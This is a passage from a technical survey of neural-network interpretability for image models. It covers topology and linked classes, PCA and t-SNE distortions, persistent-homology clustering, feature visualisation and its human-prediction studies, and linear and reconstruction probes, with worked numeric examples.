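No ReLU network without skip connections exceeded 92.8% accuracy, which is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem rules out only perfect accuracy, and a network could cut one ring open by misclassifying a thin slice of it. Olah had noted that a network can stretch the tangled part very thin and still classify most points correctly. A limit near 93% must therefore also depend on the training and the data. The collapse at 20 layers is a training problem, since it occurs in GELU networks too.

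Ren and Lim also measured the smallest distance between the rings after each layer of a five-layer network. With ReLU alone, it fell from 0.83 to 0.06 and then to 0, when the rings touched. With skip connections, it fell to 0.38 and then grew to 3.73. For the first layers of the plain ReLU network, the linking formula returned 0.50 and 0.18, which cannot be linking numbers. The formula is an integral that becomes numerically unreliable when curves almost touch.

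Trained networks also fall short of what their width allows. For ten pairs of linked spheres in seven-dimensional space, eight units per layer are enough in principle, but ReLU networks with eight units averaged 86.7% accuracy, slightly below the 87.9% average with seven. Accuracy rose to 95.4% with 14 units and 99.6% with 35.

### Looking for links in photographs

Ren and Lim looked for links in real data using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They reduced each image's 3,072 numbers to three, connected nearby images of the same class into loops, and computed linking numbers between loops from different classes. They found links between deer and dogs in 91% of repeated runs and between frogs and ships in 18%.

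They then trained eight-layer convolutional networks without skip connections to tell two classes apart. On deer and dogs, the best non-monotonic activation function reached 90.8% accuracy and the best monotonic one 89.6%. On frogs and ships, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. With skip connections, the advantage on deer and dogs disappeared, as the theory predicts.

Ren and Lim present this as a correlation, and it is weak evidence that the classes are linked in the full image space. Two curves can be far apart along a fourth dimension and still look linked in three. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem applies only if the dimensions of the two classes add up to 3,071. Researchers usually assume that natural images vary in far fewer ways. If so, one class could shrink to a point without touching the other.

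Olah has since moved away from this approach. In an online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on the 2014 post, Olah wrote that topology had led to little progress after a decade of work, and that treating concepts as directions in a hidden layer had been more successful.

### Two ways to flatten a wide layer

A layer with 1,000 units has no exact plot, so researchers reduce its activation table to two columns. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with a linear map:

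1. Subtract each unit's average from its column.
2. Find the direction along which the hidden vectors have the largest variance.
3. Among the directions at right angles to that one, find the one with the largest variance.
4. Plot each hidden vector's coordinates along these two directions.

The PCA directions are eigenvectors of the units' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Two points are at least as far apart in the layer as they are in a PCA plot, because projection can shrink distances but never increase them. Points that coincide in the plot may still be far apart in the layer.

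The other common method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together:

1. For each hidden vector i, give every other vector j the weight exp(-d_ij² / 2σ_i²), where d_ij is their distance, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1.
2. Choose each σ_i so that the weights are spread over roughly the same number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. Average the weight that i gives j with the weight that j gives i, and rescale the results to sum to 1 over all pairs.
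4. Place the points in the plane, often at random, and give each pair a weight proportional to 1 / (1 + squared distance), again scaled to sum to 1.
5. Move the points by gradient descent until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible. The error measure mainly penalises placing true neighbours far apart.

The division in step 1 discards information. If every squared distance grows by c, every weight from point i is multiplied by exp(-c / 2σ_i²), and this factor cancels in the division. Suppose points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 3 apart between the groups. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 31.64 and 31.76. All points are now almost equally far apart, but the t-SNE weights, and so the possible plots, are the same as before. This can happen in a hidden layer if each input also activates a unit of its own. Independent noise spread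 over many units has roughly the same effect.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot does not always reveal how strongly the data cluster or how extreme the outliers are. In one example, the plot has two clear clusters although the original distances are nearly equal. In another, a single badly placed point turns two clear clusters into a shapeless cloud. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE keeps round, well-separated clusters apart, but data without such clusters can also produce a plot with clear clusters.

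### Hidden layers before and after training

In 2016, Rauber and colleagues used t-SNE to follow hidden layers through training. They scored each plot by the average fraction of a point's six nearest neighbours that were in the same class. The table gives their results for networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers.

| Images | What the plot shows | Neighbours of the same class |
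|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | raw pixels | 89.1% |
| Handwritten digits | last hidden layer, before training | 83.8% |
| Handwritten digits | last hidden layer, after training | 98.4% |
| House numbers | last hidden layer, before training | 20.9% |
| House numbers | first hidden layer, after training | 52.8% |
| House numbers | last hidden layer, after training | 67.0% |

The score for handwritten digits before training surprised Rauber and colleagues, but random layers can preserve much of the similarity already present in the pixels. A well-separated plot is therefore evidence of learning only when compared with one from an untrained network.

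Rauber and colleagues made their most useful discovery in the images of house numbers, where each digit formed two clusters. One contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark backgrounds. They then converted the images to outlines, which removes this difference, and trained the networks again. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points for the fully connected network and by 0.65 for a convolutional one. The improvement supports their reading of the clusters without relying on t-SNE.

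They warned that t-SNE can introduce misleading patterns, but also wrote that clear visual separation between classes "surely implies an easy classification task". This is partly right. t-SNE never receives the class labels, so if points of one colour gather together, the hidden layer probably places images of that class near one another. But the width of the gap between two colours may be a poor measure of the distance between the classes in the layer.

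### Finding clusters before flattening

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) look for clusters among the full hidden vectors and use PCA only to plot the points. They use persistent homology, which records which features of a point cloud survive as a distance threshold grows. Each hidden vector starts as its own cluster, and two clusters merge when the threshold reaches the smallest distance between them. For points at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 on a line, a threshold of 1 leaves two clusters, which stay separate until the threshold reaches 4. The method treats a long-lasting separation like this one as structure and a brief one as noise.

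Persistent homology can also track loops and hollows, but HOLE tracks only clusters. As Athreya and Rosen point out, this makes it equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a much older method. Moving the points slightly changes the result only slightly, but adding one can change it a lot. In the example, adding a point at 4 makes everything merge at a threshold of 2. HOLE would put two densely sampled linked rings in separate clusters, although no plane separates them. A linear probe tests for such a plane directly.

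Athreya and Rosen applied HOLE to a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, using 200 CIFAR-10 images. They scored groupings of the images by purity and homogeneity. Purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster, and homogeneity is the share that lie in the largest cluster of their own class. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then reached 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11.

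The jump may exaggerate the change in the network. HOLE picks the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. If each of the 200 images is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, which gives 0.715. A grouping with a purity of 0.8 and a homogeneity of 0.5 scores 0.71, so HOLE would reject it and report 0.05. If that grouping were slightly better, HOLE would select it, and the reported homogeneity would jump to about 0.5.

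HOLE can also reveal changes that barely show up in accuracy. Storing the transformer's weights as 8-bit integers lowered its accuracy from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. However, the unmodified network's homogeneity at that layer was 0.77 in the earlier analysis, so much of this drop could come from the choice of images.

### When a large feature hides a small one

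Even an exact calculation on the full hidden vectors can miss something the network uses. Suppose a layer has three independent units. Unit h1 is 0 or 20, h2 is 0 or 6, and h3 is 0 or 2, with both values equally likely. Their variances are 100, 9 and 1. The network has two outputs, h1/20 and h3/2, so it uses h1 and h3 equally and ignores h2.

A PCA plot shows h1 and h2, which together account for 109/110 (99.1%) of the variance. Every point with h3 = 2 lies exactly on top of one with h3 = 0, so the plot gives no information about one of the two outputs. Similarity measures have the same problem. The CKA score from the previous section is 0.996 between this layer and a layer that contains only h1, but 0.01 between this layer and one that contains only h3.

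Trained networks can have the same imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The network learned both perfectly, and both outputs are simple readouts from the last hidden layer, but the easy feature explained more than half of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the points form two clusters that match the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one.

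The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, as in the two groups of XOR solutions that Theiss and colleagues found, which spreads the feature's variance over several directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared, but this analysis requires knowing the feature in advance. They found similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

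*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same set of hard features can even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features.

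Weighting every direction equally, as canonical correlation does, would not solve the problem, because the output layer in their experiment uses only two directions. Experiments that change the hidden vectors can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers often use PCA or similar tools to choose which features to change, so they may never test the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. In a simplified version of one such scheme, the secret key is 101, and a bit m is encrypted as m + 2r + 101q, where r and q are random whole numbers and r is small. The key holder decrypts a number by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. Both 512 and 712 stand for 1, because their remainders are 7 and 5. Their sum has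 remainder 12, which decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits, and their product has remainder 35, which decrypts to 1, the AND.

A system built this way could compute any logical function while its intermediate values looked random to anyone without the key. A plot or linear readout probably wouldn't reveal the features it uses. Computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may lead trained networks towards simpler representations.

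## Images synthesised to excite a hidden unit

Activation maximisation constructs a new input that makes a chosen hidden unit's value as large as possible, whereas plots and similarity measures describe how a layer responds to existing inputs. For an image network the result is a picture, so researchers also call the method feature visualisation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) relate it to neuroscientists' search for stimuli that make a brain cell fire strongly.

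For the skull networks, one picture could show a unit's value at every possible input. An image classifier has far too many possible inputs for that. A synthesised image shows a single input that brings the unit's value near the top of its range, and debate about the method is mostly over how much this reveals about the unit's response to other inputs.

### Climbing the gradient

The algorithm is short:

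1. Choose a target a(x). This can be one unit's value or the value along any direction v in a layer, a(x) = v · h(x). In convolutional networks it is often a channel, which here means the average of one filter's values over all positions.
2. Start with an image x of random noise.
3. Keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which a(x) changes with each pixel.
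4. Replace x with x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size. Apply any constraints and return to step 3.

While a ReLU unit is active, this gradient is the weight image that Montúfar and colleagues display for that unit. Each step adds a small multiple of the weight image to the input, and the weight image changes when the input crosses into another linear region. If the unit is inactive, the gradient is zero and the search stalls. Maximising the pre-activation instead of the unit's output avoids this.

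In the XOR network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) has the gradient (1, 1) wherever it is active. Starting from (0.3, 0.1) with a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (0.4, 0.2), then (0.5, 0.3). h1 rises by 0.2 at each step and never reaches a maximum. The difference x1 - x2 stays at its starting value of 0.2 because it has no effect on h1.

A constraint gives the search somewhere to stop, but the answer then depends on the constraint:

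| Constraint | Best input for h1 | Value of h1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | grows without limit |
| x1² + x2² = 1 (the unit circle) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| x1² + 4x2² = 1 | (0.89, 0.22) | 1.12 |

The last constraint restricts x2 more than x1. The result looks like evidence that h1 depends mainly on x1, although both inputs have a weight of 1.

### Constraints for photographs

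Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert developed the best-known version of the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They found that a search without constraints mostly produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but do not occur in real images. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values seem to be part of the cause, because they put checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

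One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, but this also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up. A third is to search only among images that a separate generative network can produce. These images look the most realistic, but a detail in them may come from the generator rather than the network under study.

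In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced MACO, a method that treats the image as a sum of wave patterns. It fixes each wave's strength at its level in a typical photograph and adjusts only the positions of the crests.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes such constraints in terms of probability. Maximising a(x) - λR(x), where R is a penalty and λ its strength, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) - λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about what images look like, and the resulting picture reflects both that assumption and the unit's selectivity. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels gives a smooth picture even if the unit responds equally well to a rough one.

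### One value, many inputs

The input on the unit circle that excites h1 most, (0.71, 0.71), gives it the same value as every other input whose coordinates have the same sum, such as (1.41, 0) or (5, -3.59). Someone who saw only the synthesised image, which shows both coordinates at the same level, might think that h1 detects the two occurring together.

In fact h2 does that, and it has the same best input as h1 on both the circle and the square. The two units differ at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. The network needs this difference to compute XOR, but the units' best inputs don't show it.

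Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that very different images can give a trained unit the same value. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to recognise seven facial expressions, then picked a unit at random from the third layer. They found three training images that gave it a value close to 2.5, and moved each image along its own weight image until the value was exactly 2.5. The three resulting faces all have wide-open mouths and open eyes but differ in other features, such as the eyebrows. Montúfar and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to the mouth and eyes and is invariant to the rest.

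Some different images must produce the same value in a unit, since the unit reduces a whole image to one number. The experiment further shows that these matching images include recognisable and varied faces. Comparing them also reveals which changes do not affect the unit's value, which a single maximised image cannot reveal.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove that knowing a unit's minimum and maximum guarantees little about its other values. Suppose someone knows an input that minimises a unit's value, an input that maximises it, and the value at each. If they guess that the value at any other input is halfway between these two, they are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who also knows that the function is a neural network, or that it is monotonic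 or piecewise affine.

They also prove that the extremes do not reliably show whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, if the XOR units' inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, then h1/2 and h2 both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). At (0.7, 0.7), h1/2 is 0.7, which is closer to the maximum, but h2 is 0.4, which is closer to the minimum. A rule that uses only the extremes must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

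In their analysis, the extremes always suffice only for constant functions and affine functions of a single input. With two inputs, they do not always suffice even for affine functions. The functions 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2 have the same extremes on the square, but their values at (1, 0) are 0.9 and 0.1. This result depends on the shape of the input space. On the unit circle, the best input for the first function is (0.99, 0.11), which reveals the ratio of the weights. The circle does not help with ReLU units in general, because h1 and h2 still share a best input there.

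The theorem covers the worst case, and trained units may be more regular than the functions in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues note that the same argument extends to the dataset images that excite a unit most, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

### Do synthetic images pass through the network as photographs do?

Synthetic images can drive a unit far beyond its usual range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for a model that predicts brain activity from the hidden layers of a vision network. Their images for a brain area that responds to faces raised its predicted activity to about four times the level for a photograph of a face. The images still followed a known pattern, becoming larger in scale and more complex from early to later visual areas. But Bladon and Bent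 regard them as extreme stimuli, not typical examples of what each area responds to.

An extreme value can also arise from an unusual pattern of activations in earlier layers. In the XOR network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce an output of 0, but their hidden vectors are (0, 0) and (2, 1). Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They used units in the last layer because each one is known to stand for a class of object in ImageNet.

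For each class, they synthesised images that maximise the class's unit, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They ran these images through the network and recorded the hidden vectors at every layer. They then compared the vectors with those of real photographs, using a rank correlation, which measures whether two images put a layer's units in the same order from least to most active. Writing s for the average correlation, the score for each layer is

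(s_synthetic - s_different) / (s_same - s_different).

Here s_synthetic compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class, s_same compares photographs within a class, and s_different compares photographs from different classes. A score of 1 means that a synthetic cat resembles a photographed cat as much as another photographed cat does, and a score of 0 means that it resembles the cat no more than a photographed aeroplane does.

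The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a useful picture could differ from photographs in low-level features such as texture, but the low scores extend to layers that earlier work had described as responding to parts of objects.

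The result is good evidence that the network handles the two kinds of image differently, but weaker evidence that the synthetic images lack the relevant features. Photographs of different classes share many properties, such as natural lighting and backgrounds, which raises s_different. A synthetic cat image could activate many cat-related units and still score 0 if it lacks those shared properties. The correlation also weights every unit in a layer equally, while the class unit may depend mainly on a few of them.

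Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. They also recommend running their test on any new visualisation method. People with access to a network's weights can manipulate the pictures while barely changing how the network behaves on ordinary images, so an outside auditor should not rely on the pictures.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

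If example images help someone understand a unit, they should help that person predict its response to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one with a very high value for the channel and one with a very low value, and guessed which had the high value. They also saw nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it least. The reference images were either synthetic images or other photographs.

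Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different part. They placed the square where it lowered the channel's value the most in one copy and the least in the other. The 323 participants, all crowdworkers, had to pick the copy with the higher value. Each saw only one kind of reference image, or none.

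| Task | Participants | No references | Synthetic references | Natural references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 23 | | 72% | 91% |
| Two partly hidden copies | 323 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In the first task, participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with especially clear pictures made no significant difference. With only one reference image instead of 18, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

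The comparison favours photographs to some extent, because the references and the test images come from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to understand how a network responds to natural images. The task with hidden parts is a fairer test of the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate causes from coincidences. Dog eyes, for example, usually appear in photographs with the rest of a dog's face, but a synthetic image can show eyes alone. If synthetic images isolate the cause, they should help people more than photographs do in predicting which square matters more, but they did not. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible was correct 63% of the time, so the reference images of either kind added little. The squares were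 large, however, so the test could not detect an advantage in finer details.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network tested with both. Synthetic images were more useful for a network trained to resist adversarial images than for an ordinary one of the same design, but still less useful than photographs. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than Inception V1.

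They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using test images a little below the extremes, at the 99th percentile of a unit's values. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with photographs. From extreme examples of either kind, people seem to learn about the very top of a unit's range and much less about the values below it, which is the same gap that separates h1 from h2.

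### Pictures as hypotheses

*Feature Visualization* presents synthesised images as a way to form hypotheses about a unit, not as full descriptions of it. Researchers then check the hypotheses against photographs. For example, a synthetic image for a channel in Inception V1 appears to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then synthesised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the channel most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

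Used this way, the method is consistent with the advice of Geirhos and colleagues, because photographs are used for confirmation. The experiments with people still weaken the case for starting with synthetic images, since photographs are easier to obtain and led to better predictions. Synthetic images are more useful when the dataset has few photographs that separate two explanations. Distinguishing h1 from h2 also requires inputs from the middle of the range, because the photographs with the highest values would not separate them.

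### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods change the objective. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs or parts of photographs that excite a unit, then adjusts a synthetic image until its hidden values in several layers are distributed similarly to those of the photographs. It compares the two distributions by sorting both sets of values and penalising differences between values of the same rank. This discourages repetition of one pattern, which would produce too many high values. For hidden units, it also weights each value by its estimated relevance to the target unit. Otherwise the picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on grass.

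ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, assigned MACO's images to the intended class only 29% of the time, compared with 99.9% for VITAL's. MACO's figure can be this low because an image that raises one class's score can raise another's further. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognised 13% of MACO's images and 67% of VITAL's, close to the 69% it achieved on photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct class names.

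VITAL directly matches the kind of hidden values that Geirhos and colleagues compare in their test, so a good score on that test would partly follow from its design. VITAL's images also take much of their content from the reference photographs, so they may summarise those photographs better than they reveal anything missing from them.

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a sample of images. They draw images x with probability proportional to

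p(x) exp(βa(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images and β controls how strongly the sample favours high values. If the four binary XOR inputs are equally likely to begin with and β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Target | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 7% | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| h2 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 48% |

The input (1, 1) is the most likely in both samples, but inputs with a single 1 are more likely than (0, 0) only in the sample for h1. Activation maximisation does not show this difference. As β grows, (1, 1) dominates both rows and the difference disappears.

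For real images, Zhou and colleagues approximate p(x) with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into an image in many small steps, and push each step towards higher values of the target. They applied this to features of the image network DINOv3. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden vector using a few directions from a large learned set. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of four images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Across 100 features, the people gave the diffusion images an average of 2.92 and MACO's images 1.92, at a similar level of activation. These ratings do not measure whether the images help anyone predict a feature's value. Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural-looking images could hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

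Ordinary activation maximisation is still used, often with these learned directions as targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoder features, with pixel penalties and random transformations similar to those used in 2017. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the combined activity of the units that contribute to a classifier's decision. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies activation maximisation to a network that analyses images of patients' nerve cells. Its objective includes a penalty that favours dark backgrounds, so a dark background in the resulting images is not evidence about the feature.

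*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) replaces the human participants in the prediction test with an AI model. The explanation given to the model can combine images that have high and low values of a feature with reconstructions that show the effect of raising or lowering that feature. The model must then identify which of two images has the higher value.

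## What can be read from each layer of nine image networks

Activation maximisation finds an input for one unit. A probe instead takes the hidden vectors of many labelled inputs and predicts the labels from them. A linear probe for D classes computes

softmax(Ah + c),

where h is the hidden vector, A is a matrix with one row per class, c is a constant vector, and softmax turns the D scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts only A and c. It minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of -log p over the training inputs, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. This loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The researcher then measures the probe's error on new inputs.

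In the XOR network from the first section, a linear probe classifies at most three of the four cases correctly from the input x, but all four from the hidden layer, even though (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden-layer values.

A reconstruction probe measures this loss by predicting the input itself. Its usual score is

R² = 1 - (mean squared error) / (variance of the input),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. From the hidden layer, the best guess for both x1 and x2 is h1/2. This is exact for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and off by 0.5 in each coordinate for the other two inputs, so R² is 0.5.

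| Stage | XOR, by a linear probe | R² for the input, best decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| Pre-activation z | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Hidden vector h | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Output y | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The answer becomes easier to read as the input becomes harder to recover.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, they trained a probe after each block to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it rose only once along the way, by one percentage point. The network's training loss applies only to its output, so it does not directly measure how well the earlier layers separate the classes.

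Width accounts for some of this improvement. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, which left 256 numbers per image after the first block and 2,048 after the last. A linear classifier can usually separate classes more easily when it has more numbers to work with. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

Within a layer, gains in linear separability come from the nonlinearity. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a one-to-one affine map leaves linear separability unchanged. The nonlinearity can also reduce separability. For example, a threshold can separate the pre-activations -1 and -2, but a ReLU maps both to 0.

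### What random layers can already do

A ReLU layer can make classes easier to separate even with untrained weights, as Alain and Bengio found in their untrained network for handwritten digits. Liu and Yang (2026) prove in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that two random layers are enough to separate many pairs of classes.

The theorem treats each class as a finite collection of convex cells, which can be single points or unbounded regions. If two random ReLU layers are wide enough, then with high probability a linear classifier on the second layer separates the classes completely. This requires two conditions on every pair of cells from opposite classes. There must be a gap between the cells, and the set of directions from points in one cell to points in the other, together with the limits of those directions, must not contain both a direction and its opposite.

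Any finite set of distinct points meets both assumptions, because each point can be its own cell. Two sufficiently wide random layers therefore let a linear classifier fit XOR or any other labelling of the points, including a random one. However, the widths that the theorem guarantees are sufficient can grow exponentially with the number of cells, so the theorem doesn't predict how well random layers of ordinary width separate photographs. It also shows only that a separating classifier exists. A probe trained on a sample of inputs may find a different classifier that fails on new inputs.

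Liu and Yang also give an example where random layers fail. Three horizontal strips run to the right forever, with heights from 1 to 2, from -1/2 to 1/2, and from -2 to -1. The outer strips form one class and the middle strip the other. The random weights on the horizontal coordinate are almost never exactly zero. Far enough to the right, that coordinate therefore determines which units are active, so all three strips lie in the same linear region. An affine function's value in the middle is the average of its values at equal distances above and below, so it cannot separate the middle strip from both outer ones. A network with chosen weights can separate them by giving the horizontal coordinate zero weight and computing the absolute value of the height.

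High accuracy is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the accuracy on a random network of the same shape. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports this baseline for a language model. Before training, linear probes for 164 distinctions had a median accuracy of 65% in the residual stream, the vector that each block reads and adds to. For 31 distinctions tested on hidden units, the median was 80%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50%, so the probes were detecting real differences between the inputs that the random weights had preserved. After training, the median was about 99.8% at every checkpoint reported. Scores this close to the maximum cannot show which layer or stage of training represents a distinction better.

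### Reconstructing what each layer receives

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied reconstruction probes with this kind of random comparison to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each convolutional layer, they measured how much of the layer's own input a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output.

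A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so they worked with one small patch at a time. For instance, a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 128 input channels reads 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 numbers at each position. If it has 128 filters, it returns 128 numbers. The probe's size therefore doesn't depend on the size of the image. For each layer, the procedure was:

1. Take one patch of the layer's input from each of 40,000 images for training the decoder, and one from each of 8,000 other images for testing it.
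2. Apply the layer's weights, batch normalisation and nonlinearity to each patch.
3. Fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the result. Least squares gives the best one directly, without gradient descent.
4. Calculate R² on the test patches.

They then repeated steps 2 to 4 with random weights in the layer and with weights trained for reconstruction. The patches stayed the same in all three cases because only the layer under study changed.

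In seven of the nine networks, R² for layers with filters larger than 1 × 1 started near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer. Each score compares a layer's output with that layer's own input, so the rise in EfficientNet-B0 does not mean that the network regained lost information, and a high score in a late layer does not mean that a decoder could reconstruct the photograph from it.

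### Compression and depth

Compression predicted R² more reliably than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression by counting the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, then dividing by the number of output channels. A value above 1 means the patches vary in more directions than the layer has outputs.

This effective compression can differ greatly between layers of the same shape. Four layers in ResNet50 each read 1,152 numbers and return 128:

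| Layer | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer is easier to invert because its input varies in about half as many directions.

The rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from -0.55 to -0.91 across the networks, excluding AlexNet, which has too few layers. Depth correlated strongly with R² in VGG16 (-0.97), where the same type of layer repeats. The correlation was weak and not statistically significant in ResNet50 (-0.28) and MobileNetV2 (-0.18), which alternate between layers that widen and layers that narrow the representation. In ResNet50, the 1 × 1 convolutions that increase the number of channels had an R² of about 1.0 at every depth.

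Another comparison separates the effect of a layer's input from that of its weights. Spiridonov and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 on small photographs in either 10 or 100 classes. In the last layer, R² was 0.98 with 10 classes and 0.75 with 100 in VGG16, and 0.93 and 0.49 in ResNet18. Replacing the weights of the layer under study with random ones barely changed the average difference between the two tasks, which was 0.123 instead of 0.124 in VGG16. The difference must therefore come mainly from the vectors each layer receives from earlier layers, which probably vary in fewer directions when the network has fewer classes to distinguish.

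### What training adds to random weights

In 10 of the 13 networks (nine trained on ImageNet and four on small photographs), reconstruction was slightly worse with trained weights than with random ones, averaged over layers. The average difference ranged from -0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in ResNet18 trained on 10 classes. In several networks it was smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to distinguish from the effect of the decoder.

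A small average can hide larger effects in opposite directions. To find them, the researchers copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto random weights. Two of these properties come from the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as

W = UΣV^T.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input, and the columns of U are the corresponding directions in the output. Both sets of columns are called singular vectors. The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly the layer passes on each input direction.

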